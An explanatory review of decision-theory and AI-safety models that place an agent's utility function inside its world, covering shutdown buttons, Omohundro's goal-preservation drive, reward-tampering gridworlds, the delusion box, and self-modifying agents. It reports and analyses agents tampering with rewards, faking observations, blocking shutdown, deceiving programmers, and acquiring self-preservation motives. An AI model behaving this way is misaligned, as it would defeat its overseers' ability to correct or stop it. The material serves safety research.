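# Putting an agent's own utility function inside its model of the world

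## Where a utility function can sit in a model of an agent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, and a rational agent picks the actions with the highest expected number. The usual mathematics makes this rule part of the agent's definition, so events in the world can limit what the agent does next but can't alter the rule. A physical robot's goals, if it has explicit ones, are stored in memory that a technician can rewrite, a power surge can scramble, and the robot itself may be able to reach. Since the early 2010s, AI safety researchers have built models that place the utility function, or at least the button or feedback signal people use to update it, inside the modelled world. In some of these models the agent has an incentive to guard its goals, and in others to rewrite them. The difference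 often depends on a modelling choice that is easy to overlook.

### Histories, rewards and discounting

Most of the models share a simple cycle, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out in a general form. At each time step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent's sensors deliver. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. The agent's world model assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the action.

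Other models use states in place of histories. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from numerical rewards), requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. The probabilities of what comes next then depend only on the present state and action.

A reward function scores a single step. To get the utility of a whole history, one adds up the scores, shrinking each by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

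utility = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If every score lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so even an endless history has a finite utility.

Suppose a cleaning robot scores 1 for each room it cleans, has three steps left and uses γ = 0.9. It can recharge first and then certainly clean two rooms, which is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Or it can start cleaning at once and earn 1 immediately, but its world model gives only a 40% chance that the battery will last for the other two steps. If it doesn't, the robot earns nothing more. The expected utility of cleaning at once is 1 + 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.684, so recharging is slightly better. With γ = 0.5, the later rooms count for much less, and cleaning at once is better, with an expected utility of 1.3 compared with 0.75 for recharging.

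A reward function is a rule, while a reward signal is the number that reaches the agent. In reinforcement learning, the signal arrives as part of the percept, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a special case of maximizing a utility function. A utility function can also depend on the agent's own actions, which lets a designer deny credit for a high reward signal that the agent produced by interfering with it.

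### Outside the world or inside it

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them arbitrarily. It also counts the computation of reward as part of the environment, even though that computation presumably happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control. An agent can still influence things it cannot change arbitrarily. For example, a robot that cannot set its motors to any condition it likes can still break them by driving into a wall. The convention does not rule out similar indirect influence on the hardware that computes reward.

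*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees and affects only through the screen and controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same sort of parts, can reason about and improve herself, and has no clear boundary across which inputs and outputs pass. Unlike Alexei, she has to worry that improving herself might alter her original goals in ways she would not want.

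The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the real environment contains a second AIXI agent, the first agent's hypotheses do not include that environment, and theoretical guarantees that assume they do no longer apply.

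### Three placements for the function

Suppose the cleaning robot works in an office, has a stop button on its casing, and carries a chip where its makers stored a scoring rule. A modeller can treat the robot's utility function in at least three ways.

An external utility function is part of the agent's definition. The model may include the chip as a physical object, but the chip's contents do not affect what the robot later tries to achieve. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calls such a function "Platonic" and observes that even a superintelligent agent would use no resources to protect it, because no process in the modelled universe could damage it.

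An external function can also depend on whether a button has been pressed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a function with two scoring rules. One applies if the agent observes that nobody has pressed a shutdown button, and the other, which rewards shutting down, applies if it observes that somebody has. Pressing the button changes which rule applies but not the function itself. The designers have to write both rules in advance, and the robot weighs both before anyone goes near the button. If an afternoon spent switched off scores lower than an afternoon of cleaning, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button.

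A stored utility function is part of the world state. The modeller divides the state into the function and everything else, and the agent makes each later decision using whichever function the state holds at that time. The model can therefore represent a technician installing a goal that nobody had thought of when the robot left the factory, or a power surge changing the robot's goal to one that nobody intended.

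| Event in the office | External function | External function that reads the button | Stored function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone spills coffee on the floor | Can represent it | Can represent it | Can represent it |
| A button press makes stopping the robot's goal | Cannot; the press is one more physical event | Can, if the designers wrote the stopping rule beforehand | Can, if the press rewrites the chip |
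| The robot pushes a cupboard in front of the button | Only as moving furniture | Can, including the effect on which rule applies | Can, including the effect on later goals |
| A technician loads an unforeseen goal | Cannot | Cannot | Can represent it |
| A power surge scrambles the rule | Cannot | Cannot | Can represent it |

The placements can overlap. In Holtman's model, the reward function is stored in the world state and also depends on the state of a button. Storing the function there doesn't put the whole agent inside the world, however. Holtman leaves the rest of the agent's decision-making machinery outside, so the agent is still quite different from Emmy.

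A robot with a button-reading function and a robot with a stored function may behave the same way after a press but differently before it. The button-reading function applies the stopping rule to any afternoon after a press, so the robot scores a switched-off afternoon by that rule. A robot with a stored function could score the same afternoon by the cleaning rule on its chip this morning or by the stopping rule that will be on the chip this afternoon. Placing the function in the state does not determine which rule the robot uses when it plans, so the modeller has to specify that separately.

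### A function that defines success and a function in memory

A machine's "utility function" can mean the measure its designers used to choose its behavior, or a measure that the machine itself stores and consults. For example, a simple vacuum cleaner might drive forward until it hits something, then turn and drive on. Its engineers may have compared a hundred such routines by how much dust each removed and shipped the best one. The dust score defined what counted as a good policy, but it is not stored in the machine, so someone could damage the routine but could not tamper with the score there. A more elaborate robot might keep the score in memory and consult it whenever it plans, in which case changing the memory would change what the robot pursues.

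In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring model an agent that is computed by its environment. They point out that the utility function is essential to defining the best policy, but that the policy need not represent it. Nor can a machine's behaviour alone show whether it contains a utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that in the standard setting, where self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, because one can be defined that assigns maximum utility exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. This is true even of the cheap vacuum cleaner's policy. Questions about protecting or changing a stored utility function make sense only for machines in which some physical part acts as one.

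### What an agent can interfere with

An agent that gets its score from physical machinery can tamper with the function itself, the inputs that the function reads, or the channel through which people update it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows all three in versions of one toy world. An agent moves around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds, and its designers want diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. Two numbers set the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area. Each number belongs to a tile on the grid and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. The numbers start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. The agent can correct them by visiting another tile, where the user stands.

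An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives will tamper with the function by setting both numbers to +1, and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. An agent can also leave the numbers alone but avoid the user, so that the mistaken rule in favour of rocks stays in force. This interferes with the update channel. Everitt and colleagues group it with tampering with the function, since both affect which function ends up in place. But the two need different precautions, because locking the agent's memory would not stop it from avoiding the user.

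For the inputs, the paper changes the grid so that the agent sees only four nearby squares and the reward depends on the diamonds visible in the goal area. Certain tiles add fake objects to the agent's view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The reward function is intact and calculates the reward correctly, but from false observations.

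Protecting one point in the model from tampering does not necessarily protect another. In the 2016 paper, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitably designed agent would leave its function alone, but add that the proof does not cover an agent that alters the chessboard program to receive high reward without winning. Holtman likewise assumes that the sensors work and does not address sensor deception.

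What counts as tampering also depends on the designers' intentions. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera reports, but designers don't consider this tampering. Similarly, in a bare description of the grid, the two reward tiles are squares like any others. The modeller has to specify that together they are the agent's reward function and that the agent should not stand on them.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

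The best-known argument that agents will protect their goals predates these formal models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems will come to protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained that the best way to maximise one utility function is to keep maximising it and not another.

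The cleaning robot's present utility function gives 1 point per room cleaned, ignoring discounting. A technician proposes to replace it with a function about watering the plants. The robot's world model predicts 50 more clean rooms if the present function stays and 5 if it is replaced. The robot scores both futures by the function it has when it decides, so it counts clean rooms and gives no points for the plants' health. It would even give up 10 rooms' worth of work to keep the technician out. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals, because time spent on checkers is time lost for chess.

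Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with a mistaken utility function may learn that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have an incentive to stop them from installing it, because the intended goal scores badly by its present one. They add that this incentive can extend to deceiving the programmers.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, all of which arise because the function has a physical form. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. It might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. In a conflict, an agent might add to its goals a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and show the change to an opponent to make its threats credible. The later essay adds bargains made under pressure, such as a system accepting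 an altered goal to avoid destruction. In both the revenge and bargaining cases, the agent still decides by its present function, and changes its goal because doing so serves that function better.

The argument is informal, and "almost all" is not a measured quantity. It also depends on conditions that a model can make explicit. One is that the agent's goal can change, which is false for an agent with an external utility function. Everitt and colleagues (2016) add that the agent must anticipate how a modification would affect its later behaviour, and that it must judge the future by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which contains an early formal result, assumes the last of these conditions. It shows that an agent never modifies itself if it evaluates proposed changes by its current utility function and makes them only for a strict gain.

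If the cleaning robot does not foresee that a different chip will change how it acts, it has no reason to prefer one chip over another. If it does foresee the change but scores each future day with the utility function it will have that day, it will prefer a chip that gives the maximum score for doing nothing to any amount of cleaning.

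## Agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite

Hibbard (2014) repeats the proof that an agent will never choose to modify itself if it accepts only changes that bring a strict gain, and adds that the proof also requires the environment to have no access to the agent except through the agent's actions and observations. A robot's memory chip doesn't meet this condition, because technicians can read the chip and replace its contents. In a series of papers from 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring relaxed the condition in steps, letting the environment read the agent's code, then write it, and finally compute it.

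### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) starts with an agent modeled closely on AIXI. The agent can rewrite its own code, and the environment can read that code but not change it. In the usual cycle of actions and percepts, the environment responds only to what an agent does, so two programs that always act alike have the same expected rewards. Even read-only access changes this, because the environment can then treat the two programs differently based on their code.

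Such an environment can offer a reward for becoming a particular program. In the Simpleton Gambit, the agent is offered an extremely high reward, more than it could get in any other way, for turning itself into a program that can no longer choose and always takes a default action. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* points out that a utility-maximising agent would accept, because accepting gives the highest utility.

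Suppose the cleaning robot expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Standing still forever in return for a reward of 1 per step is worth 10. The robot does better by its own utility function if it accepts this trade, even though it gives up its ability to choose.

Accepting a false offer is much worse than an ordinary mistake, because once the robot has turned itself into a simpleton, the program that could have noticed the missing reward and gone back to work no longer exists. With the numbers above, a robot that gives the offer a probability p of being genuine expects 10p from accepting, so it should accept only if p is above one half. Orseau and Ring's idea of mortality comes from the possibility of losing the original program in this way. An agent is mortal if its code can change so that it no longer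 optimises its utility function.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, cites the 2011 paper among results showing that an agent can avoid harming itself when it modifies itself directly and can predict the effects. "Harm" here must mean lost utility, since an agent that accepts a genuine gambit loses its ability to choose. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, researchers in 2017 had still mostly not studied agents that modify themselves through ordinary actions whose consequences they don't initially know. An example is a robot that drives through a puddle and shorts out part of its memory.

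### The delusion box

The same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* added two more features of real machines. An agent may be able to alter its own inputs, and the environment may be able to write the agent's code as well as read it. Ring and Orseau first studied agents that could alter their inputs but whose code was safe from interference.

Ring and Orseau use the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before receiving them. Each action then has two parts. One is an ordinary action in the world outside the box, which they call the inner environment. The other is a program for the box, which takes whatever observation the inner environment produces and returns the one the agent receives. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. A robot has a delusion box if it can hold any picture in front of its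 camera or put any number on the wire that carries its reward.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that use the same decision rule. Each predicts its observations with a world model ρ, weights the utility of each future step with a horizon function w, and takes the action with the highest expected total. The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on the future |
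|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Equal weight on steps up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once | Halves with every step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal weight on steps up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that ρ gives the history | All weight on one step, a fixed distance ahead |

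The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know at the outset that there is a box, so let P(DB) be the probability it gives to there being one, and let r be its expected reward per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at least P(DB). Doing without the box brings r if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then at most

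P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

Using the box is certain to be better once P(DB) is greater than 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r). Moving the terms with P(DB) to one side gives P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. For r = 0.9, it is about 0.91, so an agent that already does well needs to be surer of the box.

The agent may switch earlier, because the derivation compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for ignoring it. If the agent also expected only 0.5 per step in a world without a box, it would gain from trying the box as soon as P(DB) passed one half. Ring and Orseau don't show how an agent becomes confident that there is a box. They assume that its exploration has already made P(DB) high enough for the argument to hold.

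Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that this proof requirement would not stop an agent from using the box. The box does increase utility as the agent's function measures it.

The goal-seeking agent can use the box to succeed sooner. Its utility depends only on its observations, so it can program the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If faking the goal takes 2 steps and reaching it takes 10, the fake is worth 2⁻² and the real goal 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will then use the box if P(DB) is above 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. This argument applies only when faking the goal is faster than reaching it.

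The prediction-seeking agent benefits from a delusion box because it can use the box to write its own future observations and then predict them perfectly. The argument that it will eventually discover this is based on how many prediction errors it makes while learning. A predictor of this kind makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q with prior probability ρ(q), because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the true environment had a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, learning it could take about 300 errors. The class of all environments that contain a delusion box has a higher prior probability than any one of its members. If that probability were, say, 2⁻²⁰, the agent would need only about 20 errors to become confident that it has a box. It would then have no reason to keep learning about the complicated world outside the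 box.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason not to use the box. Its utility is highest when its observations have ruled out as many candidate environments as possible. Output from a program it wrote itself rules out very few, because every environment with a working box would produce the same output. Observations of the inner environment can rule out many more. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent won't use the box consistently. They make the argument for an idealised version that forecasts with the true environment's program, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

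Hibbard points out that the argument works if programs for the box cannot generate truly random observations. Otherwise, the agent could use the box to produce static and have an endless supply of observations it couldn't predict. Hibbard also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is highly specialised, so its immunity to the box is of limited use to designers who want an agent to do something else, such as clean offices.

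Hibbard's alternative is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard gives the example of an owner whose two dogs are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about how the dogs are and estimates this from a mental model, so a film of happy dogs would be no substitute. Hibbard's toy environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent can observe two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. One of the variables changes at random about once in a hundred steps, so the agent has to keep watching to know the third. The agent can set both observations to any values, but this would leave the third variable unchanged and make it harder to guess.

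Specifying the utility function is difficult because the designers must write it before the agent has learned its model. In the toy example, they can specify "the environment variable that is not observed" and rely on the learned model containing exactly one such variable. To describe a clean office, they would have to pick out the right part of a far more complicated model.

### When the environment can write the code

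An agent whose program cannot be altered loses nothing by using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau then remove this protection by placing the agent's code in the inner environment, where other processes can change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. Each action now has a third part, the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that the agent will actually run, which may differ from what it proposed.

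The agent's original code, c₀, picks the action a with the highest value v(h, a), where h is the history so far and

v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × [w(t, |h′|) u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))].

The sum runs over every possible observation o, each of which includes a possible next code c. The longer history h′ is h with the action a and the observation o added. The term ρ(o | ha) is the probability of that observation, including the code, given the history and the action. The utility of the longer history is u(h′), and w(t, |h′|) is the weight of that utility as seen from the present time t. The last term, v(h′, c(h′)), is the value of the action the new code would take next.

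The important change is in the last term. For an agent with unalterable code, this term is the value of the best available action, because the agent can count on being there to choose it. A modifiable agent has to allow for whatever program will be running, so if c is a simpleton, the future is worth only what a simpleton's actions would bring.

However, u and w belong to the code doing the calculation now. The agent therefore anticipates what different code would do but scores the results by its current utility function, as Everitt and colleagues require for self-modification to be harmless.

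### How a reward-seeking agent becomes a survival agent

Ring and Orseau also introduce a survival agent for comparison, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its current code is identical to its original code, and 0 otherwise. It needs accurate information about threats to its code, so in most circumstances it would not use the delusion box.

They argue, for a special case, that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave in exactly the same way. In this case, the agent already knows how its environment works, and the environment can replace it with only one other program, a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The agent can overwrite its reward and still receive all the information that the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

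While its code is intact, this agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, because any lower reward would be suboptimal. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its original code was in place at the previous step. The survival agent's utility follows the same rule, and both agents look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions.

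In this position, a cleaning robot with a horizon of 100 steps might have to choose between cleaning a stairwell and sitting in a locked cupboard. At every step in the stairwell, there is a 1% chance that something will permanently replace its program with the simpleton. The cupboard carries no such risk. Because the robot can give itself a reward of 1 per step in either place, its expected total reward is 100 in the cupboard and about 63 in the stairwell, however dirty the stairs are. The robot still observes the true reward for cleaning, but that reward doesn't affect its choice.

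The result depends on how bad the replacement is, because a reward-seeking agent protects its code only as far as its rewards depend on that code. If the environment could also install a different program that kept the box at 1, the rewards would continue without the original code, and the agent would have no reason to prevent that change. A survival agent would still resist it.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. They extend this statement, without proof, from the special case to real reward-seeking agents under "reasonable circumstances", and from agents that know their environment to agents that are still learning about it. The special case does show that an agent can have a strong motive to preserve itself that nobody gave it, and that this motive can come from its ability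 to falsify its own reward.

Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. An agent that aims to survive and considers this environment likely enough will never take action 0 again. If the real environment stopped deleting the program after action 0 the next day, the agent would never find out. By not exploring, the agent may miss information that it needs to survive.

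The other agents face a harder choice when the environment can change their code. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace its observations to fake success, and then it can't see threats. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe state and then use the box, or to pursue the real goal in the inner environment. It might make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The box becomes more attractive if the real goal is dangerous to pursue.

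The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which its only possible replacement is a simpleton that lets the real observations through. In a complicated world, those observations would cause many errors, so the agent has good reason to protect its code. But to watch for danger, it must observe the real world, and each observation risks a wrong prediction.

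The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact, because a simpleton cannot choose informative actions, but staying intact isn't enough. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a closely related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. Even an intact agent gets no utility if nothing surprises it, so it has to keep engaging with the inner environment. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes further than their arguments can support, since they compare only four utility functions, and an agent can behave as designed without being useful or safe. Hibbard warns that such an agent is as open as others to unintended instrumental actions, which are steps that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources.

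### Memory that the environment can alter

An agent that bases its decisions on its history must store a record of that history, and someone who can't change the agent's code may still be able to edit the record. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, show that in some environments where the record can be edited, only truly random behaviour is optimal. Hibbard describes one of their examples, in which every deterministic reward-seeking agent always gets a reward of 0, while an agent that picks at random among ten actions has an expected reward of 0.1. He compares this to matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player can lose every round.

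An agent might check for interference by testing whether its recorded actions are ones its own program would have chosen. Orseau and Ring found that such checks cannot always make the agent certain whether interference has occurred. Hibbard suggests a small secure memory holding keys that the agent can use to authenticate the rest of its records. The agent would then have reason to guard the secure memory, much as the reward-seeking agent guards its code.

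### Storing the whole agent in the environment

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring consider the agent's code and memory together. They begin with two earlier ways of ranking agents, both of which leave the agent outside the environment. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the top score, but would compute forever without taking an action. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality instead ranks programs by how well they do on a particular machine with limited time and memory.

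A space-embedded agent's code and memory are stored in the environment, but a separate computer with unlimited computing power runs the code. At each step, the agent's current policy proposes the next policy, and the environment determines what the next policy actually is. Actions and observations don't need a separate channel, because the environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory and read actions from it.

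Such an agent can at least represent the possibility that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions even in principle. They acknowledge that one could let outsiders propose new code to a Gödel machine, along with a proof that the code is better, but the machine would still control what it accepted.

Access to the code also rules out a strong kind of optimality. For any program, there is an environment that gives that program a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other program 1. The program cannot raise its reward by acting differently, because the reward depends only on its code. So no reward-seeking agent can do at least as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. One program can still do better than another on average, but the average depends on how likely each environment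 is. Calling an embedded agent optimal therefore requires specifying a distribution over environments.

### Letting the environment compute the agent

The separate computer is still unrealistic, since no real machine has more computing power than its world can provide. Orseau and Ring remove it in their final model, where the environment carries out the agent's computations. A space-time-embedded agent is a pattern in the environment's state, and it can think only as fast as the environment's processes allow. Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with several memory tapes, one of which is set aside for the agent. The environment uses the agent's tape just like its other working tapes.

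Only a sequence of agent states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on remains in the mathematics. The value of a sequence up to time t − 1 is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

The sum runs over every state πₜ that the environment might produce next. For each state, the equation adds the discounted utility of the longer sequence to the value of everything after it, then multiplies the total by the state's probability. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs no longer than a fixed number of bits. Without this limit, the best program could be infinitely long when nothing is known about the environment. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the most bits that programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to the initial program, which may later grow or shrink as the environment computes it.

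The only choice in the equation is π₁, which the programmers select before the agent starts. Everything after that follows from the environment's rules, so the equation does not maximize over later actions. The programmers are also part of the environment, so their choice is itself a result of those rules.

Suppose engineers compare two programs for the cleaning robot by counting only the rooms each cleans over four days. The first cleans three rooms a day but lets anyone rewrite it, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will permanently turn it into a plant-watering program after the first day. Its expected score is 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5 rooms. The second cleans two rooms a day and blocks all changes to its code, so it scores higher, with 8 rooms. If the engineers also want technicians to be able to give the robot new tasks, they have to include that in the score.

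The 2012 model puts the whole agent inside the world, where the environment can alter every bit of it, but ranks possible agents by a utility function u that stays outside, as part of the definition of the best program. Neither program therefore needs to contain a count of clean rooms. If one of them happened to store a goal and a power surge scrambled it, that would be one more event in the history, and the results would still be scored by the original u. In the 2011 equation, by contrast, u is written into the code that does the planning.

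Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits would allow a patch of 100 by 100. One small pattern in the patch is its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. It might need elaborate machinery for detecting and avoiding gliders, but no cell has to record that the heart is valuable.

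The agent and its heart may also drift away from the cells where they started. After the first step, πₜ is best read as the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates, and the designers can make that part as large as they like. They could assign high utility to grids with many live cells anywhere, and the agent's own survival would then matter only as a means to that end. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear, and they leave open what it means for such an agent to live or die.

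The model also avoids a problem of self-reference. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions is part of the world whose future it is calculating, which is one reason AIXI cannot model itself. Orseau and Ring score every possible initial program by what would happen if it ran. This doesn't solve the problem for the agent, and the best program handles self-reference only as well as its environment requires.

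### How much the general model can explain

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the space-time model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Hibbard had objected more specifically in 2014 that the equation relies on the probabilities ρ, but the framework gives no way to calculate them because it makes no assumptions about how an agent observes its environment. Orseau and Ring had themselves written that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which in their model stands for the universe we live in.

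The objection is strong where tampering is concerned. Ring and Orseau could say what a modifiable reward-seeking agent would do because they had limited the environment to one possible replacement program and specified that program's behaviour. The space-time equation has no such limits. Depending on the choice of ρ and u, the best initial program may guard its code or invite people to rewrite it. The equation defines the best program in each case, but it gives no way to determine which case applies or to find the program. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, since hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about. They defend it as a more accurate description of general intelligence, which real environments can alter and destroy.

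Later researchers added assumptions to get more definite answers. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a similar model in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* for an agent that approves a change to itself only if it can find a suitable proof. They warn that if the agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while if the reasoning is too weak, the agent can't approve obviously good ones. Hibbard proposes an agent that learns an approximate model of itself from its past and uses that model to evaluate improvements.

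More recent theories of embedded agents don't always include modification of the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, and uses this to describe the agent's capabilities relative to its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists what a good theory of embedded intelligence should achieve, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that an agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

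## Which utility function judges the future

An agent that can rewrite its utility function could judge a plan by the function it holds now or by the one it will hold while carrying out the plan. Ring and Orseau's equation for a modifiable agent uses the current function. In a 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues treated the choice between the two as a design decision that builders could get wrong, and proved the consequences of each option.

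### Actions that also choose the next goal

In the paper's utility self-modification model, every action combines a world action, such as a chess move, with the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent with function uₜ at step t outputs (world action, uₜ₊₁), and at step t + 1 it does whatever is best according to uₜ₊₁. It keeps its goal by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. In a companion model, the agent chooses its next policy directly, but only from policies that have names, because there are too many policies for every one to be an option.

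The agent can install any available utility function at any step, and it knows exactly which actions do so. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate its powers on purpose, reasoning that if an agent with this much access leaves its goal alone, one with less access will too. Only the agent can change the function, so the model excludes changes caused by technicians or power surges. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A chess program that learns by updating its estimate of each position may later play a different move in the same position, but one fixed rule still determines its moves from its history.

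Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial function, u₁. An agent does well if the expected total of u₁ is high, given what the agent and its later versions actually do. This assumes that u₁ captures what the designers want.

### Three ways to value an action

To value an action, the agent needs to know which utility function will score each future step and which policy will choose the action at that step. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they answer these two questions.

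| Agent | Expected total it maximises at step t | Function that scores step k | Policy it expects to act at step k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁ | The one it installs at step k | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ | The current one | Its present policy |
| Realistic | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ | The current one | Whichever policy its modifications have put in charge |

Each sum runs over every step k from t onward. The hedonistic agent wants to rate each future moment highly when that moment comes. The ignorant agent plans as if its actions could never affect the agent itself. This is typical of designs that keep agent and world strictly apart. An agent could also know about self-modification but leave it out of its valuations.

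The chess agent discussed earlier finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that honest play scores 0.6 per step by the original function. After the switch, the agent has no reason to prefer good moves, so from the next move on its play scores only 0.1 per step by the original function.

The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it would install. Switching to that function is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and honest play is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, so the agent switches.

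The ignorant agent scores the future with the original function and expects to keep playing as it does now, so it calculates 6 whether or not it switches.

The realistic agent also uses the original function, but it foresees that it will play bad chess after switching. The move it makes while switching is still good, worth 0.6, and all later moves together are worth 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Switching is worth 1.5 in total, compared with 6 for honest play, so the agent doesn't switch.

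### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Theorem 14 states that, for the hedonistic agent, always installing a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy after any history, whatever world actions go with it. Under this policy every future step scores 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The same holds if the agent correctly predicts how its modified self will behave, since it will score that behaviour with the new function too.

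An agent that has made this switch may not care about being shut down, or it may care only about surviving to keep receiving its score. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. A hedonistic agent that foresaw engineers restoring the chess function would expect a utility of 0.6 per step afterwards instead of 1, so it would have a reason to stop them.

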